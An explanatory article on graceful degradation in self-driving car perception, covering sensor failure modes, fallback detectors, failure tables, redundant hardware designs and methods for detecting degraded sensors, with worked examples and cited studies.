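# Graceful degradation in autonomous vehicle perception: fallback detectors after sensor failure, and the errors they do not cover

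## Sensors, detectors and the kinds of failure

Graceful degradation means continuing with reduced function after a failure, instead of stopping abruptly or operating as normal. In self-driving vehicles, the term mostly concerns perception, the sensors and software that produce a description of the vehicle's surroundings. If a sensor fails, the vehicle switches to a less capable or more cautious way of detecting obstacles, slows down, and stops if necessary.

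*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes two small electric cars used to record a public dataset in Boston and Singapore. Each has six cameras, five radars and a single lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) spinning on its roof. The lidar turns 20 times a second, so a car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 70 centimetres per turn. If the lidar fails at that speed, the car needs about 19 metres and just under three seconds to stop when braking firmly at 5 m/s². It needs another source of obstacle positions until it stops, or for the rest of the trip if it drives on.

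A sensor-health monitor, which checks whether each sensor's data are present, timely and usable, has to detect that the scans have stopped. The learned detector, a neural network trained on labelled examples to report the class and location of each object present, has lost one of its inputs. The vehicle therefore switches to a fallback detector that uses only the cameras and radars, and it lowers its speed.

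A lidar failure may affect more than obstacle data. On the *nuScenes* cars, the software also used the lidar to locate the car on a map to within 10 centimetres, and each camera fired when the lidar beam swept across the middle of its view. In a vehicle built like that, a lidar failure could also disrupt positioning and camera timing, unless the designers gave both an independent source.

### What each sensor measures

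A camera records the colour and brightness of the light arriving from each direction, so it is the sensor used for traffic lights, lane markings and the flashing lights of a school bus. It is also usually the best sensor for distinguishing kinds of object. It does not measure distance, so software has to estimate depth from the geometry of the image, and the estimates can have large errors. Low sun, darkness and a dirty lens all degrade the image.

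Lidar sends out laser pulses and, in the common design, times the echoes. Distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light, so a wall 30 metres away returns an echo after 200 nanoseconds. The result is a point cloud, a set of measured positions in three dimensions. Lidar works as well in darkness as in daylight, but the points thin out quickly with distance. Caesar and colleagues counted up to 12,000 points on an object 3 metres away and at most 100 on one at 80 metres. Lidar records the strength of each echo but not colour. Very absorptive surfaces return little light, and glass is also a problem, as *3D Human Pose and Shape Estimation from LiDAR Point Clouds* (2025) notes.

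Fog, rain and snow scatter a lidar's beam. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) uses a fault-injection toolkit, software that deliberately corrupts recorded sensor data. To simulate fog, the toolkit multiplies the strength of each lidar echo by exp(−2σr), where r is the distance and σ, the density of the fog, is 3.912 divided by the visibility range. An echo from half the visibility range therefore keeps 2% of its clear-air strength. The paper presents the formula as a way to adjust the severity of the fault, not as a model of a real lidar's range.

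Radar sends out radio waves to measure range and, through the Doppler shift, relative speed. It reaches 200 to 300 metres and works well in fog and darkness. But its returns are even sparser than lidar's and less precise in position, it may barely detect wood and glass, and reflections off walls or barriers produce ghost objects where the road is empty.

Cameras, lidar and radar are not always good substitutes for one another. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey, rates both cameras and lidar as poor in bad weather, and only radar as very good. A car that loses its lidar to a broken motor still has good cameras, but if fog disables the lidar, the fog has probably degraded the cameras too.

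### From raw data to a planned path

Waymo's safety report (2020) describes the software in its driverless taxis as perception, behaviour prediction and a planner. Perception has several steps. When a pedestrian steps off the kerb 25 metres ahead, the sensors record a patch of pixels, a cluster of lidar points and perhaps a radar return or two. Detection turns these into a box with a position, a class ("pedestrian") and a confidence score. Sensor fusion combines information from the different sensors, either before detection, inside one network, or afterwards by merging the boxes from separate detectors. Tracking links the boxes over time into one object with a speed and a heading. Prediction estimates the paths the object might take, and the planner picks a path and speed that keep the car clear of them.

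An error early in the chain affects the later stages. If the detector draws no box around the pedestrian, that is a missed detection, and once tracking can no longer bridge the gap, the planner receives an empty road. If the box is there but is labelled "bicycle", that is a misclassification. The planner still has an obstacle to avoid, but prediction now assumes the wrong kind of movement. Waymo points out that pedestrians move more slowly than cyclists and change direction more suddenly. Shifting labels of this sort preceded the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018. A false alarm is the opposite of a missed detection, as when a radar ghost produces a box on an empty lane and the car brakes unnecessarily.

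The usual summary score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. In the *nuScenes* version, a predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and its centre is within a set distance of the real object's centre, measured on the ground. The benchmark repeats the test at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, so a box of the right class that is 0.8 metres off fails only at 0.5 metres.

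Suppose there are four pedestrians and the detector produces four boxes. In order of confidence, the boxes are right, right, wrong and right, so one pedestrian is missed. Each box changes the recall, which is the share of real pedestrians found so far, and the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that are right. Recall and precision are 25% and 100% after the first box, 50% and 100% after the second, 50% and 67% after the third, and 75% and 75% after the fourth. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, here 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, which is about 0.69, or 69 on a scale of 100. The benchmark also leaves out the part of the curve below 10%, which changes the figure slightly. The mAP is the mean of these values over ten classes and four distances.

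The score weighs every class equally, so traffic cones count as much as pedestrians. It also counts a misclassification twice, as a miss in one class and a false alarm in another, although a mislabelled obstacle is much more useful to the planner than an undetected one. A ten-point drop in the score is therefore a poor guide to how often the car fails to brake.

### Broken sensors, spoiled data and wrong answers

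A component fault is a breakdown in the sensor or its built-in software, such as a dead camera, a worn laser diode or a crashed driver program. ISO 26262, the standard that covers malfunctioning vehicle electronics, distinguishes the fault from the error it causes and the failure that may follow. In the roof lidar, a loose connector would be the fault, an empty point cloud the error, and the loss of obstacle measurements the failure.

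An input is degraded when the sensor works as built but glare, fog or mud on its window spoils what it records. Possenti and colleagues call these cases faults too, though they note that the strict ISO definition of a fault excludes them.

In a performance insufficiency, every sensor works properly and the data are clean, but the detector still gives the wrong answer because its design is not good enough for the situation. For example, it might draw no box around a person carrying a mattress across the road in daylight because its training examples included nothing similar.

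A sensor-health monitor is built to detect component faults and degraded inputs. It detects missing or stale frames by checking timestamps and frame order, and a blocked patch or a loss of contrast by checking the statistics of the data. Some component faults are harder to catch this way, such as a knock that shifts the lidar's mounting by a degree. Each sensor then looks fine by itself, and only a comparison between sensors reveals the error. In the mattress case, however, the data are present, timely and usable, so the monitor is correct to report the sensors as healthy.

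This last kind of failure is easy to overlook. The toolkit from Possenti and colleagues has 94 routines for corrupting camera, lidar and radar data. Its category of software faults covers only the sensor's embedded software, and the taxonomy explicitly excludes the errors of neural networks further down the chain. That scope is reasonable for a study of sensors, but an engineer could run all 94 routines without injecting a case in which a network misinterprets clean data.

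The line between a degraded input and an insufficiency is not sharp, though. Thin haze may leave an image that a person would call usable but that a particular network misreads. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from the US road-safety regulator to Tesla, defines reduced visibility partly by its effect, as airborne matter or light that the vehicle cannot clear and that keeps the system from properly classifying objects or the way ahead. On that definition, whether the data are usable depends on which detector has to use them.

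### Carrying on, slowing down and stopping

Engineers have used terms such as fail-safe and fail-operational inconsistently to describe what a system does after a fault. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found that some publications use "fail-operational" for a car that keeps full function, while others use it for one with just enough function left to stop. They define these terms by whether the system remains in a safe state, meaning it poses no unreasonable risk, whether it still provides its function, and whether its performance stays at the nominal level.

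| Behaviour | Definition | The car without its roof lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Safe, with its function intact at nominal performance or better | A second lidar covers the same view and the trip continues at 50 km/h |
| Fail-degraded | Safe, with its function intact but below nominal performance | Cameras and radars supply the obstacles and the car continues at 30 km/h |
| Fail-safe | Safe, having given up its function for a well-defined condition | The car pulls over and stops |
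| Fail-unsafe | Unable to maintain a safe state | The car continues at 50 km/h and misses pedestrians |

These labels apply to a particular combination of faults, not to a vehicle. The same car may be fail-degraded when it loses the lidar and fail-unsafe when it loses both the lidar and the front camera. Stolte and colleagues also explicitly assume that a system without faults can always maintain a safe state, because its designers have already dealt with the limits of the technology. A car that overlooks a pedestrian while every sensor is working has no fault in this scheme, so it would count as operational. The taxonomy is useful for the roof lidar example but does not cover the mattress.

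The fail-degraded row corresponds to a degraded mode, a defined state in which the vehicle keeps driving with less perception and tighter limits on speed or manoeuvres. Those limits are easiest to understand in relation to the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to drive. Waymo lists these as geography, road type, speed range, weather and time of day, and gives a single fixed route on slow streets in daylight as an example of a very narrow domain. Losing a sensor in effect shrinks the domain, so a street that was inside it at night may be outside it without lidar.

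When the vehicle can no longer operate even in the smaller domain, it seeks a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state for a trip that it cannot or should not continue. ISO documents differ on whether this condition is the same as a safe state. Stolte and colleagues argue that it need not be safe, because it is the condition that the safety mechanisms lead to, and its risk may still exceed what is acceptable. For example, other drivers must still avoid a car stopped in a live lane just past a bend.

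Who carries out the fallback depends on the kind of vehicle. In driver assistance, it is the human driver, who either watches the road throughout or, in more automated systems, takes over on request. After a failure, the software mainly needs to warn the driver in time. Waymo built a motorway system in 2012 that relied on drivers to take over on request, and found in internal tests that they trusted it too much and did not watch the road carefully enough to take control safely.

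NHTSA's letter concerns the same weakness in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system. The agency is investigating nine crashes in which the software allegedly failed to detect its own degraded state in glare, fog or dust and warn the driver appropriately. It has not established that this defect exists. According to the letter, the drivers may not have known that the system could not handle the conditions or that they needed to intervene. The agency also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

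A driverless vehicle has no driver to warn, so it must reach the minimal risk condition by itself. This ability is part of what defines Level 4 on the scale of the standards body SAE International. Waymo's current technology page describes a second computer that runs constantly in the background and stops the car if it detects that the main one has failed. The page also lists duplicate steering, braking and power. This is the company's own account, but a car without a driver would need backups like these.

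### Why a worse detector is not a cautious one

A car running on its fallback detector drives more slowly as a precaution, but the detector's output may not be conservative.

In an invented example, a street has 100 pedestrians. The normal detector, with lidar, finds 95 of them and raises 5 false alarms. The camera-and-radar fallback, set to the same confidence threshold, finds 80 and also raises 5. Its mAP would be lower, and it would be less safe because it misses 20 people instead of 5. It is not any more cautious than the normal detector. Lowering the threshold makes the software act on boxes it would previously have dropped. The same fallback might then find 92 pedestrians and raise 60 false alarms. It is now conservative, meaning that it reports an obstacle when in doubt. Its mAP is unchanged, because mAP is calculated across all thresholds and so cannot show which one the vehicle uses.

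*Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) reports counts of hits, misses and false alarms at one fixed threshold alongside the mAP. It treats recall as the more critical figure for pedestrians and cyclists, since a miss is more serious than a false alarm. An assessor would want the same counts for a fallback detector. Lowering the threshold cannot recover a pedestrian for whom the network produces no box at any score. Driving slowly gives the vehicle more time to react to someone detected late, but it helps much less when the detector never finds the person.

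Manufacturers also have reason to reduce false detections, because cars that brake needlessly annoy their passengers and surprise the drivers behind them. NHTSA asks Tesla to list the changes it made to reduce false detections and needless braking related to poor visibility, and to report how each change affected the rate of missed detections.

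## Listing the sensor failures and the perception left after each

A fallback detector can use only the data that still reach it, so before building one, engineers list the ways each sensor can fail and work out what the car can still perceive in each case. They record the results in a table. Each row shows the sensor, how it fails, how that affects its data, the region or distance lost, which other sensors still cover it, and what driving the car is still allowed to do.

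The table applies to one particular car, because the entries depend on where the sensors are. EE World describes an older Waymo layout with a roof lidar that reached beyond 300 metres in every direction and smaller lidars at the corners for nearby objects. Without the roof lidar, that car would still measure short distances on every side but would lose the long-range measurements.

The example below uses an invented car that drives in town at up to 50 km/h. Its front lidar, in the middle of the bumper, covers 60° to either side of straight ahead and detects pedestrians up to 80 metres away. Two smaller side lidars, one at each front corner, detect them up to 20 metres away, and their fields of view overlap in front of the car. Five radars and six cameras cover all directions. The driving limits are illustrative.

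| Sensor | Way of failing | Effect on the data | Region or distance lost | What still sees it | Permitted driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front lidar | Total loss | No scans | Measured distances ahead beyond 20 m | Radar for vehicles; cameras | 30 km/h to a nearby stopping place |
| Front lidar | Partial field of view: mud on a third of the window | No points in a 40° wedge on the right | Right kerb beyond 20 m | Cameras; radar for vehicles | 30 km/h, no right turns |
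| Front lidar | Loss of every second beam | Half the scan lines | Pedestrians beyond about 40 m | Cameras, less well at night | Normal by day, 40 km/h at night |
| Front lidar | Frozen or late scans | Plausible but old positions | True distances, and anything that has moved | As for total loss | As for total loss |
| Front camera | Miscalibration by 1° | Sharp image, wrong directions | None, but objects 40 m away appear 0.7 m to one side | Lidar for positions | 30 km/h, ignoring this camera's positions |
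| Front camera | Dirt or water on the lens | Blurred patches | Signals and objects behind the patches | Lidar and radar for obstacles; another camera for signals, if its view overlaps | Clean the lens, or stop before the next traffic light |
| Front camera | Glare from low sun | Saturated pixels | Signals and objects near the sun | Lidar and radar for obstacles | Slow down or change route |
| Front radar | Grime or a bad repair in front of it | Fewer, weaker returns | Distant vehicles and their speed | Front lidar; cameras | Normal in clear air, none in fog |
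| All cameras and lidars | Fog | Low contrast, weak echoes | Everything beyond a certain distance | Radar for vehicles | Slow to suit the visibility, then stop |

### Working out what the car has lost

Some entries, such as the loss of every second lidar beam, need a calculation. A lidar of this kind stacks its beams vertically, and each beam traces one line across the scene. If the beams are 0.2° apart, about 12 lines cross a pedestrian who is 1.7 metres tall and 40 metres away. If every second beam fails, only six lines do, and the pedestrian has to be 20 metres away for the lidar to capture the same vertical detail.

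If eight neighbouring beams fail instead, the lidar loses fewer lines but leaves a 1.8° gap between the beams on either side. At 40 metres the gap is about 1.3 metres high, tall enough to fit a small child. An entry for lost beams should therefore record which beams are missing as well as how many.

Frozen or late lidar data can be more dangerous than none, because the scan looks normal. At 50 km/h, a scan that arrives 0.2 seconds late places a parked car ahead 2.8 metres further away than it is. If the delay is known, the software can correct for the vehicle's own movement, but it can only estimate what a pedestrian has done in the meantime. Beyond some delay, it is safer to discard the scans and treat the lidar as lost.

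The column listing which sensors still cover a region also depends on what information the car needs from that region. Waymo (2026) says that its newest cameras have built-in cleaning systems, and that lidar and radar provide redundancy when a camera's view is limited. This is reasonable for obstacles, but neither lidar nor radar can tell a red light from a green one. A car with a dirty front camera may therefore be able to avoid every vehicle at a junction but be unable to determine whether it may enter.

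### One cause, several sensors

Fourteen sensors form 91 pairs, but the list needs rows only for pairs in which one sensor backs up the other, especially if something they share can disable both. Most pairs can be left out. A left rear camera and a front radar, for example, rarely fail together or cover for each other.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of two lidars fails about once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail within the same hour about once in 100 million hours. If both lidars run from one power feed that fails once in 100,000 hours, losing both becomes about a thousand times more frequent. A table that lists only single-sensor failures would omit this case.

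| Shared cause | Effect on the data | What still sees the surroundings | Permitted driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power feed | Every sensor on the feed stops at once | Sensors on the other feed | Depends on the region they cover |
| Computer | Sensors work, but nothing processes their data | Sensors connected to a second computer | Reduced driving or a stop under the second computer |
| Clock | Correct measurements with the wrong times | Each sensor by itself, if its own timing is sound | Slow down, stop merging data, then stop the car |
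| Weather | Cameras and lidars degrade together | Radar, mainly for vehicles | Slow down and leave the affected road |

A clock fault is easy to leave out of this list because no sensor has failed. If the lidar's timestamps fall 100 milliseconds behind the cameras', the software in a car travelling at 50 km/h merges measurements taken 1.4 metres apart. For a vehicle approaching at the same speed, the lidar and camera positions differ by 2.8 metres, and the software may treat one vehicle as two.

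Duplicate sensors don't protect against bad weather. A second lidar of the same type helps if the first one's motor breaks, but it loses range in the same fog, so the backup has to be radar, which Waymo (2020) says also works in rain and snow. A single low branch could also break several sensors, because designers often put lidars and cameras in one roof housing.

### What dirt and damage did in tests

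The effects on the data have to be measured. In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, a Virginia Tech study for NHTSA, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) tested lasting damage such as pitting, tree sap and poor bumper repairs. The study did not cover sudden failures or passing weather.

The researchers mounted four lidars, four radars and two cameras on a car. They drove it behind a second car at varying distances, and also weaved towards that car while it stood still. Satellite positioning gave the true positions to about 10 centimetres. The researchers placed sandblasted, tinted or coated acrylic sheets in front of the lidars and cameras. In front of the radars, they placed plastic panels carrying materials such as blacktop, spruce needles, steel-reinforced epoxy, or body filler over metal mesh. They prepared low, medium and high levels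 of each.

The most heavily sandblasted sheet reduced the number of points a 128-beam lidar received from the target car, about 13 metres away, from 2,050 to 62, a loss of 97%. The heaviest layer of sealant, which imitated tree sap, did much less harm to a solid-state lidar, reducing its points from 666 to 425. With either three or twelve coats of shellac, the camera could not identify the target at all in three of the four manoeuvres. Most of the other sheets did not change the camera's maximum range.

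Sixty-two points might still be enough to find a car, but the researchers used the target's known position to pick out its points, which the software in a car on the road cannot do. They had also dropped their pedestrian target after the early tests because it returned so little of the lidar's light. These figures therefore do not apply to pedestrians, who would start with far fewer points.

The team then used the same materials to cover the radar, but not the camera, on three production cars that combined data from both. They drove each car at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards a soft, stationary dummy car. In Vehicle 1, collision warning and automatic braking both failed in 6 of the 14 combinations of material and severity tested. In Vehicles 2 and 3, neither function failed in any of the 15 combinations. Adaptive cruise control, which follows a moving vehicle, kept working in all three cars.

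The error messages did not match the loss of function. With the thickest layer of steel-reinforced epoxy, Vehicle 1 displayed an error only after about 15 minutes. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 12.5 kilometres in that time. Vehicle 3 displayed errors even though its braking still worked.

An assessor should therefore be wary of applying one vehicle model's row to another, even for the same dirt on the same kind of sensor. Testing only the worst case is also risky. On Vehicle 3, thin and thick layers of sealant over the camera disturbed lane detection, while a medium layer had little effect, though the researchers tested each thickness only once.

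Several manufacturers told Stowe and colleagues that their systems switch off when a health check detects degraded performance, because the driver remains responsible. For a driver-assistance car, the last column of the table may therefore contain only "feature off, warn the driver".

### Choosing the fallback sensors in advance

*Redundant Hardware System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chi, Andrade and colleagues, 2024), a Waymo patent application, divides a driverless car's sensors, computers and power supplies into two groups, A and B. It calls the groups "operating domains", a term that here refers to hardware rather than the roads and weather in which the car may drive. Duplicating everything may be impractical because of cost and space, so each group only has to provide a minimum field of view and enough computing power to perceive and plan.

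In normal operation, both computers can use sensors from both groups. After a sensor error, computer A processes only the sensors in group A, computer B processes only those in group B, and one of the two computers drives the car. In one example, group A has cameras that adjust their exposure automatically, while group B has cameras with a fixed exposure, which may have a dark filter. The fixed-exposure cameras could help with the glare case in the table. In another version, each group always has a front camera for traffic lights.

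In the application, how the car may drive depends on the view that remains. One example has six sensors around the car, in two groups of four. Both groups include the two forward-facing sensors, and each has a different two of the others. With only one group, the car may stay on the motorway in a slower lane or at the minimum posted speed, or it may change to a route with fewer turns or less traffic. If only the two forward-facing sensors remain, it may choose a drop-off point near its current position instead of the planned destination, and turn on its hazard lights.

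Each power supply has a backup battery. An electronic fuse between the supplies opens if it detects too much current, too little voltage or overheating, so that a fault on one side does not spread to the other. Chi and colleagues also describe separate paths for the return current, since a shared ground connection could disable both sides.

Sharing sensors weakens the separation, though. In one example, both groups use the same all-round lidar, each at reduced vertical resolution. If computer A crashes, group B can still use that lidar, but if the lidar's motor breaks, both groups lose it.

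Waymo's cars may differ from the design in the patent application. Waymo publicly lists a second computer, duplicate power, and independent collision-avoidance systems that can slow or stop the car if the main system does not respond. These backups are consistent with the application, but the list does not show which sensors would still work after a particular fault.

*Systems And Methods For Implementing An Autonomous Vehicle Response To Sensor Failure* (Batts, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a patent application from the supplier Aptiv, describes a simpler rule. The software counts the sensors whose data it has classed as unreliable. The car keeps driving with the remaining sensors until the count reaches a threshold, then makes an emergency manoeuvre to a safe place such as the road shoulder. If every sensor is lost, the car can use its last reliable data, estimate its position from its own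 movement, or request information from nearby vehicles.

The count can give important sensors more weight, but a sum still doesn't account for which sensors can replace each other. Suppose every sensor has a weight of 3 and the car stops when the weights of the failed sensors reach a threshold of 7. Losing the front lidar and the front radar gives 6, and so does losing the front lidar and a rear radar. The car keeps driving in both cases, although in the first it may have no measured distances ahead. Lowering the threshold to 6 would make it stop in both.

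*Adaptive Error and Sensor Management for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2014 paper from Munich by Frtunikj, Rupanov and colleagues, gives a set of logical rules for each driving function. Automatic braking for pedestrians is fully available if the camera, the radar, the brakes and the detection software all work. If the radar loses one of its two network links, the function drops to level 1, and if the radar fails altogether, it drops to level 2. If none of the rules holds, the function is unavailable.

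Their software also allows a lidar to replace the radar if the lidar's angle of view and range are at least as large, and braking then returns to its full level. This rule is close to the "what still sees it" column, but a computer can evaluate it while driving. A lidar could pass both checks and still be a poor replacement in fog, so the rule would also need to include the weather.

### Worked example: the front lidar fails

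Suppose the invented car loses its front lidar at 50 km/h. A pedestrian stands 15 metres ahead of the bumper and 4 metres to the right of the car's centre line, about to step into the road. The side lidars are 0.9 metres on either side of the centre line.

If the lidars' views did not overlap, the side lidars' views would begin 60° from straight ahead, where the front lidar's view ended. If the pedestrian did not move, the right-hand lidar would first detect them when the bumper was 1.8 metres away, which would leave 0.13 seconds. Until then, the car would depend on its cameras and whatever the radar picked up.

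Turning the side lidars inwards so that their views begin 15° from straight ahead reduces the missing region from 120° to 30°. At a distance of 20 metres, the gap is still about 12.5 metres wide, which covers the car's own lane and the lanes beside it, and the pedestrian is still inside it. The table should therefore record the missing region in metres on the road as well as in degrees.

In the overlapping layout, each side lidar covers 10° past straight ahead, towards the opposite side. The right-hand lidar now detects the pedestrian immediately. The only nearby region neither covers is a triangle in front of the bumper, 1.8 metres wide and 5.1 metres long. This gap matters most when the car starts up, because the software has no earlier scans to show whether someone is already there.

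However, the side lidars find pedestrians only up to 20 metres away. Firm braking from 50 km/h takes about 19 metres, which leaves almost no time for detection and reaction. From 30 km/h it takes about 7 metres, which leaves about a second and a half.

The front radar also detects vehicles further ahead and measures their relative speed, but it is less reliable at detecting stationary objects. In the Virginia Tech tests, two unobstructed radars had trouble tracking a parked car while the car carrying them weaved. At low speed they tracked it only within 40 metres, although their specified range was more than 75 metres. At the higher speed, one radar never tracked it properly.

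| What remains besides the cameras | What the car can measure ahead | Permitted driving |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap, no radar | Almost nothing | Stop at once, in the lane if necessary |
| No overlap, with radar | Most vehicles, few pedestrians | Brake, and pull over only if the way is clear |
| Overlapping side lidars, no radar | Objects within 20 m | 30 km/h to the nearest stopping place |
| Overlapping side lidars and radar | Objects within 20 m, and most vehicles beyond | 30 km/h to a nearby drop-off point |

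Sensors that can change their field of view can also create the overlap. Stelzer, Strasser and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation of Novel Safety Concepts for Automotive Perception in Real-World Environments*, using a research vehicle with three short-range depth cameras in place of lidars. When the middle camera failed, a walking pedestrian disappeared from the point cloud. The software then widened the views of the other two, and the pedestrian reappeared in less detail because the cameras had to lower their resolution to keep the same frame rate. The change took a few milliseconds. They demonstrated this at close range and did not count hits and misses, so the test supports the principle more than any particular speed.

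The coverage left by the overlapping layout also depends on why the sensor failed. If the front lidar stopped because its power feed failed, and the right-hand lidar uses the same feed, only the left-hand lidar remains. From its position, the pedestrian is 18° to the right, outside its view, which ends at 10°. The car could have continued at 30 km/h after losing only the front lidar, but now it has to stop. Connecting the side lidars to a different feed from the front lidar would avoid this.

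## Detecting that a sensor has failed or degraded

The driving limits in a failure table take effect only after software has detected the failure. Until then, the car keeps its normal speed and plans with missing, old or wrong data, so a monitor that detects failures slowly can be nearly as bad as having no monitor.

The simplest monitoring methods check only whether data arrive. Checking whether the data are usable is harder, takes longer and leads to more mistakes.

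### Missing and late messages

The simplest monitor is a timer. A lidar that turns 20 times a second delivers a scan every 50 milliseconds, and each scan restarts the timer. If the timer runs out, the monitor reports the lidar as lost. An engineer might set the limit at 150 milliseconds, because a busy computer sometimes delivers a scan late and a tighter limit would cause false alarms. At 50 km/h, the car travels 2.1 metres in 150 milliseconds. Many lidars send each scan as dozens of small packets, and a timer on the packets can detect within a few milliseconds that they have stopped.

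Each sensor message usually carries a counter, a timestamp and a checksum, which is a number calculated from the data so that the receiver can check whether they changed in transit. A jump in the counter reveals a lost scan, an old timestamp reveals a late one, and a checksum that doesn't match the data reveals a corrupted one.

Frozen data are harder to detect. If a faulty driver program keeps sending the same scan with a new counter and timestamp, the repeated scans pass all of these checks. Software can catch this by comparing consecutive scans. Real measurements always contain some noise, so two identical scans almost certainly mean a fault. A wrong clock can also make the timestamp check fail to catch old data. If the lidar's clock is 100 milliseconds ahead, a scan that is 100 milliseconds old appears to be new.

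Checks that sensor data arrives complete, on time and with valid checksums take little compute and are rarely wrong, but they do not test the measurements themselves. A lidar with mud across its window still passes them.

### Self-test

Many sensors also test their own hardware. A lidar can measure its motor speed, temperature, supply voltage and outgoing pulse strength, and send a fault code if any of them leaves its permitted range. A camera can add a few rows of pixels with known values to every frame. If those rows arrive altered, the fault is in the electronics.

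Tests of this kind run continuously and can report a fault within a frame or two. They can also detect a weakening laser before the point cloud becomes noticeably thinner. Other tests, such as a full memory check, interrupt the sensor, so it runs them only at startup. In a taxi that drives all day, a fault that only these startup tests can detect could stay hidden for many hours if it develops after the morning startup.

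A self-test mostly misses problems outside the sensor's housing. For example, a lidar whose mounting has shifted by a degree passes every internal test. Some sensors detect dirt on their own window by measuring changes in its reflection, but this method cannot detect a badly repaired bumper several centimetres in front of a radar.

### Point counts and image statistics

To detect dirt or fog, the monitor has to examine the measurements. For a lidar, it can start by counting the echoes in each scan.

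Suppose a clean lidar receives 60,000 echoes per scan on a city street and 30,000 on an open bridge, where many beams hit nothing within range. If mud covers a third of the window in the city, the count falls to 40,000. No single alarm threshold works in both places. A threshold of 45,000 detects the mud but raises a false alarm on the bridge, and a threshold of 25,000 misses the mud in the city.

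Counting lidar echoes by direction helps detect mud on the sensor. If the lidar covers 120° and the software counts echoes in 10° sectors, a patch of mud might leave four sectors empty, and they stay empty while the scenery changes. After five seconds at 50 km/h, the car has moved about 70 metres, so open space is an unlikely explanation. Beams aimed at the road a few metres ahead allow a faster check, because they should always produce an echo. However, a wet road can reflect those beams away from the sensor, so this check may raise false alarms in rain.

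For a camera, the monitor can measure the share of saturated pixels, the contrast, and the sharpness, meaning how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. Low sun produces a large saturated patch, which the monitor can detect in a single frame. Fog lowers contrast, but so does a blank wall or the inside of a tunnel. Dirt on the lens produces a patch that stays still while the rest of the image moves, so the monitor can detect it only when the car is moving.

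Statistics for a whole image can also miss a small obstruction in a critical place. If a camera covers 60° with 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, a pedestrian half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall, 40 metres away, occupies about 23 by 78 pixels, or less than 0.1% of the image. A water drop just large enough to hide that person barely changes the image's average contrast or sharpness.

### Learned classifiers for blockage and glare

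A learned classifier replaces these hand-set limits with a neural network trained on labelled images of clean lenses, dirt, fog and glare. It can learn to distinguish thick fog from a blank wall even when both have the same contrast. The network can score a single frame, but engineers often require a high score over several frames before the monitor raises an alarm.

This kind of monitor can misclassify. A low fog score is only the network's estimate that the image is clear, whereas an expired timer means that no scan has arrived. The estimate is least reliable for conditions with few training examples, such as airborne dust. If engineers trained the monitor and the learned detector on the same recordings, both could fail on the same unusual image. The car would then continue at full speed while the detector missed a vehicle ahead and the monitor reported a healthy camera.

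Labelling the training images is also difficult. The same haze can be harmless for one detector but count as degraded input for another, so engineers would have to review the labels whenever they changed the detector.

*Sensor Degradation Detection Algorithm for Automated Driving Systems* (Darab and Witcher, 2023) describes a learned monitor for lidar and radar. The project, at Safe-D, a US university research centre for transport safety, shows how hard it can be to detect sensor degradation. It left out cameras to limit its scope, so its results do not apply directly to glare or a dirty lens.

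VTTI's *Sensor Degradation Detection Algorithm* (2022) used recordings from a study of about 5.5 million ordinary car trips. The team sorted 8,960 crashes, near-crashes and similar events by factors such as weather, road alignment, lane and traffic density, which gave 1,078 different combinations. After removing near-duplicates, it chose 100 events with good data and rebuilt them in simulation. It then varied each one, for example by changing when a lane change began or how fast the other vehicles moved, to produce 1,155 simulated events.

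The researchers tested a real lidar and a real radar on a track in different levels of rain, then used the measurements to alter the simulated signals so that the degradation was realistic. The simulated rain could build up, ease off or stay constant. The software turned each signal, about 29 seconds long, into a picture of how its frequencies changed over time. The researchers then retrained GoogLeNet, a network designed to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, to classify each picture as showing ordinary noise or degradation.

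The network classified 70.37% of the validation examples correctly. Guessing would have been right about half the time, because each event supplied one normal and one degraded example. The validation set also seems to have been small, at about 35 examples. Training took 280 steps of ten examples over 20 passes through the data, which implies about 140 training examples, and Darab and Witcher describe an 80:20 split between training and validation. A score of 70% on 35 examples could be off by 15 points in either direction.

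The researchers also replayed events step by step, giving the network only the data available up to each moment, and recorded when it first reported degradation. The network performed poorly on the first 44 events, so they did not evaluate the rest. They wanted detection in less than a second because the driver began to react less than a second before impact in most of the recorded crashes. That is a rough target, since a useful monitor would give a warning well before a crash was imminent.

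Darab and Witcher attribute the low accuracy mainly to a shortage of training data. They also suggest that the network should first estimate the severity of the degradation, and that software should then convert the estimate to a yes or no. Their yes-or-no test counted both light rain and a tropical storm as degradation, although light rain changes the signal much less.

### Comparison between sensors

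Software can detect a miscalibrated camera, such as the one turned by 1° in the failure table, by comparing its object positions with the lidar's. A single comparison is weak evidence, because the two positions never match exactly. Suppose the difference normally varies by about 0.7 metres from one object to the next, which is about the error a 1° turn causes at 40 metres. If these variations are independent, averaging over 50 objects reduces the uncertainty to about 0.1 metres, which is small enough to reveal the shift. Observing 50 objects might take seconds on a busy street and much longer on an empty road at night.

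The result still does not show which sensor is wrong, but a third source, such as a radar or a map of lamp post locations, can settle that. The camera and the lidar can also agree when both are wrong, for example when fog hides a pedestrian from both. Besides revealing sensor faults, comparing detected objects can expose errors in the learned detector's output.

Safe-D also tried this approach on GPS. Its DeepPOSE network estimates the car's speed and direction from an accelerometer and a gyroscope, which rain does not affect. Software then compares the resulting path with the GPS path and reports degradation if the difference exceeds a threshold.

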